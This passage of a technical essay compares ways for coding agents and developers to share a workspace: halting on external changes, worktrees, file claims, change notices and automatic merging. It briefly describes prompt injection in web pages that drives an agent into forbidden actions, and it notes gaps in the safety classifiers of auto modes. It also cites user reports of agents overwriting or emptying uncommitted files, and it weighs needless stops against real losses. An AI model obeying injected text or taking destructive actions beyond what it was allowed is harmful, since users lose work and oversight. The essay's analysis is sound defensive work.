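| 10:01 | Sees the change in `tax.py` and halts | Keeps working |
| 10:02 | Waits | Sees the change in `billing.py` and halts |
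| 10:10 | Resumes at the developer's request and edits `invoice.py` | Waits |
| 10:11 | Keeps working | Resumes, sees the change in `invoice.py` and halts |

When agents A and B share a workspace, better attribution of changes leads to more useless alarms. Every edit by A is external to B, so if each agent makes 100 changes, a detector that catches 95% of external changes will raise about 95 correct alarms for each agent, almost all of them useless. The developer also has to answer questions about edits they have never seen.

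A shared write log would prevent most of these stops. The harness would record which agent made each change and for which task. An agent that found a logged change by a known agent would then re-read the changed content instead of halting. If two edits really conflict, a fixed rule, such as letting the agent that started first continue, keeps both agents from being left waiting. An orchestrator that knows both tasks can also answer many of the agents' questions itself.

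The agents could also message each other, as a user's sessions in the Code tab of Claude's desktop app can. Each session can send a limited number of messages before it waits for the user to type again, and in November Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20. Such a limit keeps two agents from exchanging messages forever, but it can also leave them both waiting for a person.

### Stops that someone triggers on purpose

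If an agent stops at every change, anyone who can change a watched file can halt it. If the trigger is based on modification times, running `touch billing.py` is enough, because it updates the file's time without changing its text. A script could run that command every minute.

Some people might have a good reason to change a file to stop the agent, such as a colleague who has no access to its session. A proper stop button is better, because the agent may not check the file for another half hour.

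If an unexpected change anywhere in the workspace triggers a stop, an attacker who can write only to a harmless folder, such as one for uploads or logs, can halt the agent. This risk is more serious than when the attacker can edit the source code, because that attacker can already do more harm than halting an agent. Repeated false alarms can also make a real change easier to miss. A developer who has dismissed 20 alarms about an upload folder may dismiss the next one without noticing that it concerns `billing.py`.

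Attackers can also exploit limits on blocked actions. If text planted in a web page leads an agent to attempt three forbidden actions in a row, an unattended Claude Code run in auto mode will end. Ending the run is still better than letting a hijacked agent keep trying, but it lets the attacker stop the user's work.

There seem to be no published cases of anyone halting a coding agent this way, but the precautions take little effort. The harness can compare text as well as timestamps, exclude upload and log folders from the trigger, and combine repeated alarms from one source into a single report. It shouldn't ignore that source completely, because an attacker could set off false alarms first and then change something important unnoticed.

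### Relying on the stop

The detector in the opening example misses an external change in about one session in ten, since $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.10$. If the developer assumes that nothing collided because the agent didn't stop, they may skip reading the diff, and nobody finds the damage.

Relying on the stop makes things worse when the developer's own check would have caught more than the stop does. Few people would find 95% of lost edits by eye, so relying on a detector that does would usually be an improvement. A developer could much more easily do better than a prompt rule that works in only about half of cases, as in the earlier example. Anthropic similarly says auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

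In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that a mode that was supposed to ask before potentially unsafe actions failed to protect months of uncommitted work. They had given Codex a link to an old online copy of their project, said that its code was outdated and asked whether Codex could update from it or use it. According to the user, Codex replaced the newer local files with the old copy. Neither Git nor the editor's history could restore the lost work, and the user had no backup. This is one person's account, without logs.

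If the account is right, Auto-review probably never checked the overwrite, because it checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, and replacing project files normally doesn't. In the example by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar gap. It lets the agent edit project files without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that users can review those edits through version control. But reviewing edits doesn't restore uncommitted work the agent has overwritten. Anthropic has since given the classifier the output of `git status` before commands such as `git reset --hard`, but this doesn't cover ordinary file writes.

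A harness can discourage false confidence by ending each task with a short statement of what it checked. For example, it could report that it found no outside changes in the 12 files the agent edited, but did not check files written by shell commands. Developers can also test the stop by changing one line while the agent works, so that little is lost if the agent overwrites it.

### When a false stop is the cheaper mistake

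The best argument for cautious stops is that a false stop usually just wastes some time, while overwriting an uncommitted edit may destroy it permanently. If stopping takes 15 minutes and four hours of work are at stake, the earlier threshold for stopping is a 6.25% chance of harm. Even with the noisy detector in the opening example, 24% of alarms are correct.

However, an alarm can correctly identify who made a change and still be useless. If only one external change in ten would have led to a loss, the chance that a given alarm was triggered by a harmful change falls to 2.4%, below the threshold.

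Habit weakens the defence further, because a stop averts a loss only if the person answers well. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If developers prevented the loss at that rate, and each stop still took 15 minutes, mostly waiting for a reply, the threshold for a worthwhile stop would rise to 46%. At the 5% rate measured after 50 prompts, it would exceed 100%, so no stop would be worthwhile.

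Stopping makes sense when the agent can stop before it writes, the edit has no other copy, the developer can answer within minutes, and stops are rare enough to get attention. It no longer makes sense if the edit is saved in a commit or a backup, or if a false stop would waste a whole night. If the agent is repairing a service that customers are using, waiting can do more damage than losing an edit.

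Reports of lost work don't always support a rule about external changes, either. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a command that opened each file for writing, which emptied it, before reading it. The command damaged about 54 files. Undo had no visible effect, and restoring the project from Git lost the uncommitted work.

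The agent itself ran that command, and in the Codex case the lost work was already there when the session began. A rule that stops the agent when other people make new edits would not have prevented either loss, but a copy of the project folder made before the damage would have saved most of the work in both cases.

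## Sharing a workspace with fewer stops

An agent has less reason to stop if other people's changes can't reach its files during a task, or if it can deal with those changes as they arrive. Developers can arrange this by giving each agent its own copy of the files, having agents claim files before editing them, notifying agents of changes that affect them, or letting software merge everyone's edits continuously.

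### A separate worktree for each agent

OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes how the Codex app can run each task in its own Git worktree. The developer's rounding fix then goes into a different copy of `billing.py` from the agent's, so the agent can't overwrite it and doesn't need to stop. If the user starts from a branch that has the developer's earlier uncommitted edits, Codex copies them into the new worktree, so the agent still gets them.

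Each worktree uses disk space for its own files, installed packages and build caches. By default, Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees it manages and saves a snapshot of each one it deletes. When Codex moves a task from a worktree to the developer's own directory, files that Git ignores stay behind, including any local settings stored in them.

A shared directory can also cause trouble when no source file changes. Git records a worktree's current branch in a single file called `HEAD`, so an agent that switches to a new branch also switches every other agent in the directory. In *Give Every AI Agent Its Own Git Worktree*, Koehler describes three such mix-ups in one morning with five Claude Code agents. In two of them, an agent's commit landed on another agent's branch. Switching to a new branch created at the current commit leaves the source files unchanged, so hashes and version checks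 on those files would not detect the switch.

The two agents with their own worktrees had no collisions. Koehler now has every agent print its directory path as its first step. If the agent is in the shared directory, it halts and reports "shared worktree detected". This hard stop causes little disruption because the agent has no half-finished work and a formatter can't trigger it. The agent still has to follow the instruction, and one morning's work is little evidence of how reliably it does.

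### How often the merge fails

Separate worktrees postpone conflicts until someone merges the results. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measures how often Git can't complete such a merge. It covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 open-source repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40.2% of the repositories, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time.

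Xu and colleagues took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and had Git merge the two branches in memory. This worked for 716 pairs, and the other 31 lacked the necessary history.

| Who wrote the two pull requests | Pairs tested | Conflicts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent product | 601 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different agent products | 115 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

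The lower rate is closer to ordinary practice, since 99.5% of overlapping pairs came from a single product. About 27% of the conflicts arose because one pull request deleted a file that the other changed, and 15% because both added a file with the same name.

Xu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they counted only conflicts in the text. But the rates could also overstate the problem. Two pull requests can be open together because one has waited weeks for review, and some pairs may be rival attempts at the same task that nobody would want to merge together. Git's line-based merge also reports a conflict when two developers add unrelated methods in the same place, as *MergirafSemi* (2026) explains.

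In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested agents' pull requests against the main code instead of against each other, and found conflicts in 27.67% of 107,026. They left out pull requests that developers had already merged, so the rate for all pull requests is probably lower. Conflicts were much more common in larger pull requests, affecting 9.9% of the group with a median of two changed lines and nearly 30% of the group with a median of 25. Merging small pieces frequently should therefore help, although larger changes may also tend to touch busier code.

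### Clean merges that break the program

Git can merge two changes without a conflict and still produce a broken program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example from a service that stores prices in a database. One agent adds a cache of prices the program has already looked up, and makes the existing update function clear the old price from the cache. A second agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. The two changes merge cleanly. But if the program looks up a price of 100, lowers it to 80 with the new function and looks it up again, it still gets 100.

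To count such failures, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. With $F_A$, $F_B$ and $F_{AB}$ as the sets of failing tests, the number of failures caused by the combination is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|.$$

In the first experiment, agents redid 417 pairs of real pull requests to Django, which Django's developers had already reviewed and merged. Only one of 834 runs had a failure of this kind. In the second, a script renamed a real Django function, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. Of these 108 runs, 105 (97%) failed this way.

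Neither result shows how often agents break each other's code in practice. Review had probably removed incompatibilities from the real pull requests, whereas the second experiment forced the agent to use a function that was changing. Xia and colleagues say that answering the question would require records of parallel work before anyone reviews it.

A clean merge can lose text. *CooperBench* (2026) describes a case in which one agent added functions to a module while another rewrote a class in the same region. The merge reported no conflicts, but the new functions were missing from the result, and the program failed when it tried to import one. Somebody therefore has to run the tests again on the merged code, even if they passed in each worktree.

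### What worktrees still share

A worktree separates files but not the services those files refer to. If both copies contain the same database address, one agent can delete a column that the other agent's tests need. If both agents try to run a test server on the same port, the second normally fails to start, and its agent may then unknowingly test the first agent's code. Cloud resources such as storage and message queues have the same problem.

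Developers can give each worktree its own database and port, though this takes more setup and memory. OpenAI suggests moving a task to the developer's own directory when only one instance of an app can run. *CoAgent* points out that a live customer database or a running cluster usually can't be copied for each agent. An agent using one of these still needs to stop before a destructive action, even if it has its own worktree.

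Worktrees can share permissions too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a user tells Claude Code in one worktree not to ask again about a shell command, the approval normally applies in every worktree of that repository.

### Locks and claims

Agents that stay in one directory can avoid collisions by reserving files. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, calculate how often they would collide otherwise. If each of $N$ agents picks one of $K$ files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

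$$1 - \prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right).$$

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and about 81% with four. Cho and Lee expect the true rate to be higher because agents working on the same task tend to pick the same files.

A lock prevents such collisions, but waiting for it can cancel out the benefit of having several agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that Cursor had agents claim tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Some updated the file without taking the lock at all. Cursor then switched to version checks, which were simpler and more robust, but with no hierarchy among them, the agents avoided difficult tasks. It now has planner agents assign tasks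 to workers.

Locks can also cause deadlock. Suppose one agent has locked `billing.py` and needs `tax.py`, while another has locked `tax.py` and needs `billing.py`. Each waits for the other forever. Programmers usually prevent this by making every program take locks in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, but an agent seldom knows in advance which files it will need. The alternative is to detect the deadlock, undo one agent's work and restart that agent.

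If an agent crashes while it holds a claim on a file, the file stays locked until somebody clears the claim. A time limit solves this. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system that frees a crashed agent's claim after 120 seconds. But a short limit can also take a file away from an agent that is waiting for a long test run, so the harness should keep renewing the claim while the agent's process is alive. It should still check the file's version at each write in case an agent returns after its claim has expired.

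Claims can cover more than files. *ATM* (2026) proposes a check before writing that also applies to generated files and to registries that several agents edit. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents claim whole tasks by adding text files to a shared Git repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. Each agent worked in its own clone. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by changing the tests so that each agent got different files to debug.

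Claims don't protect the developer's rounding fix, because ordinary editors ignore them.

### CoAgent: telling agents what changed

A notice can prevent many of the failures that occur even when changes merge cleanly. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the change to the Django function, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. A script had written the description from the finished change, so it was complete and accurate. Notices can help less in messier conditions, and most SWE-Shift runs failed even when agents received a notice.

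*CoAgent* builds a whole system around notices. It sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent gives each one a rank. The final state should match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in that order.
2. Every tool declares which objects it reads and writes. An object can be a file, a database row or a running service.
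3. When an agent reads an object, CoAgent returns a version that includes writes by agents ranked before it and leaves out writes by agents ranked after it.
4. A write takes effect at once, without a lock.
5. If the write changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context before its next step. The model judges whether its plan depends on the change and redoes only the affected actions.
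6. If a later-ranked agent has already written to the same object, CoAgent undoes that write, applies the earlier-ranked one and then restores the order. It can skip this if the later-ranked write replaced the whole value anyway.
7. An agent can finish only when it has dealt with all its notices.

Notices go only from earlier-ranked to later-ranked agents, which prevents an endless loop. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8. Agent A must set $x$ to half of $y$, and agent B must set $y$ to half of $x$. If each agent reacted to the other's writes, the numbers would keep shrinking. With A ranked first, A sets $x$ to 4 and ignores whatever B does. B gets a notice that $x$ is now 4, sets $y$ to 2 and stops.

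CoAgent must be able to undo writes in step 6, so each writing tool has three parts: one saves the information needed to undo a change, one makes the change, and one reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the tables and their contents. An email or a payment can't be reversed, so CoAgent holds it back until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

The main experiment used ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from a live Kubernetes cluster. The experimenters designed the second task in each pair to collide with the first. They compared CoAgent with four baselines, running each pair ten times per method with the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the lock baseline, agents locked everything they read or wrote. In the version-check baseline, an agent whose data had changed restarted its whole task.

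| Method | Average speed | Average token cost | Time in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Locks | 1.04 | Higher | 53.1 s |
| Version check and restart | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a correct state. CoAgent came within about 5% of having the agents work in sequence. In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent misjudged a notice. The lock baseline averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run, because both agents read widely at the start and then each needed to write something the other had locked.

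In the example, one agent repaired services that were running a faulty version of their software, while another set up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent had read the faulty version before the repair. CoAgent sent it a notice, and the agent corrected that one setting 6.4 seconds after the repair. With the restart baseline, the same agent threw away about 32 seconds of work.

The comparison makes version checks look worse than they need to, because it restarts the task after a conflict. STORM rejects only the outdated write, which wastes far less work. The experiment also ran only two agents at a time, and every pair was set up to conflict, so the speed gains may not carry over to ordinary programming.

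CoAgent can't track what an arbitrary shell command reads or writes, so a second agent builds tools on request that declare what they read and write. In a separate test, agents with these tools solved 63 of 71 cluster tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary shell. No agents competed over the same state in that test, so the gain probably comes from better tools.

This scheme doesn't suit a developer well. CoAgent wouldn't detect a save from an ordinary editor unless the harness reported it. If the harness did report it and ranked the developer first, every agent would get a notice of the rounding fix. But CoAgent would then hold back every email until the developer finished, and it isn't obvious when a developer has finished.

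### Automatic merging

Shared document editors use a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) to let several people type at once. The software gives each inserted character its own identifier and a fixed place in the sequence. Every copy of the document therefore ends up the same, whatever order the edits arrive in, so nobody has to wait and no merge can fail.

Pugachev applied this to coding agents. One agent writes an outline of a program with placeholders for the missing parts, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds for other claims to arrive, and continues only if its name is still there. A final agent checks the program and tries to repair inconsistencies.

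Pugachev ran six small web-programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times with agents working in sequence and 50 times in parallel.

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% |
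| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% |

On average, working in parallel took 13.1% longer. In the three slower tasks, the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code. Pugachev points out that they were faster per character in five of the six tasks, but a user has to wait for a working program, however much code it contains. A language model graded the parallel programs 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality.

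None of the 600 runs had a failed merge, because the CRDT guarantees that merges succeed. The merged code may still not make sense, since two agents can declare the same variable twice or disagree about a type. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both kinds of task, so these figures can't all measure the same thing. The true rate is therefore unknown and could be far above 10%.

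Cho and Lee combined a CRDT with file claims and messages between agents. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a financial ledger, and another model graded the code from 0 to 1. The full system averaged 0.669, compared with 0.575 for a shared CRDT workspace without claims or messages, 0.544 for a single agent and 0.456 for separate workspaces combined at the end. The claims and messages seem to matter more than the merging, although each group had only 11 to 32 runs. The 0.456 is weak evidence about Git worktrees, because that method didn't merge files and kept only the later version when both agents had written the same one.

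A CRDT protects the rounding fix only if the harness also sends the agent's work as edits to the version the agent read. If the harness instead compares the agent's finished file with the current document, it will treat the fix as text to delete, and the CRDT will delete it from every copy.

### Two agents and a developer in one module

Suppose two agents and a developer start editing the same version of `billing.py` at 10:00. Agent A renames `compute_total` to `invoice_total`. Agent B adds a function, `refund_total`, that calls `compute_total`. The developer corrects the rounding inside `compute_total` and saves without committing.

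With separate worktrees, nobody has to stop for anyone else's edits. Git won't merge over the developer's uncommitted edit, so the developer commits it first. The three edits are on different lines and merge cleanly, but `refund_total` now calls a function that doesn't exist. A test run will reveal this if any test uses `refund_total`.

With claims, A reserves the file and B works on something else. B later reads the renamed function and calls it correctly. A may still overwrite the developer's fix unless the harness checks the file's version.

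With notices, B learns of the new name and changes its call. Both agents can also account for the rounding fix, provided the harness watches for the developer's saves and the models judge the notices correctly.

With automatic merging, all three edits are in the file within seconds. The fix survives if the harness sends proper edits, but B's call is broken, and the developer may get errors while testing the rounding.

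Under the original Codex rule, B stops when it detects the rename, and A stops when it detects the fix, so the developer has two questions to answer.

| Arrangement | Rounding fix | B's call | Main cost | When a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worktrees | Safe | Broken until someone runs the tests | Disk space and a merge | If edits contradict each other at the merge |
| Claims | At risk without a version check | Correct | B's waiting time | If a claim is stuck or someone ignores it |
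| Notices | Safe if the harness reports it and A responds well | Correct if B responds well | Tools that declare reads and writes | If an agent can't reconcile the change with its task |
| Automatic merging | Safe with proper edits | Broken until someone runs the tests | A program that may not run in the meantime | If the merged edits contradict each other |
| Hard stop | Safe if A notices it before writing | Correct after B re-reads the file | Two interruptions | Every time |

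Worktrees protect the fix best, because they don't depend on either agent noticing it. A short message to B about the rename would probably prevent the broken call too, and is much easier than building all of CoAgent. The developer would then step in only if the edits contradict each other at the merge, after both agents have finished. If A also had to change a table in a database that all three use, the worktrees would not help, and A should ask before making that change.
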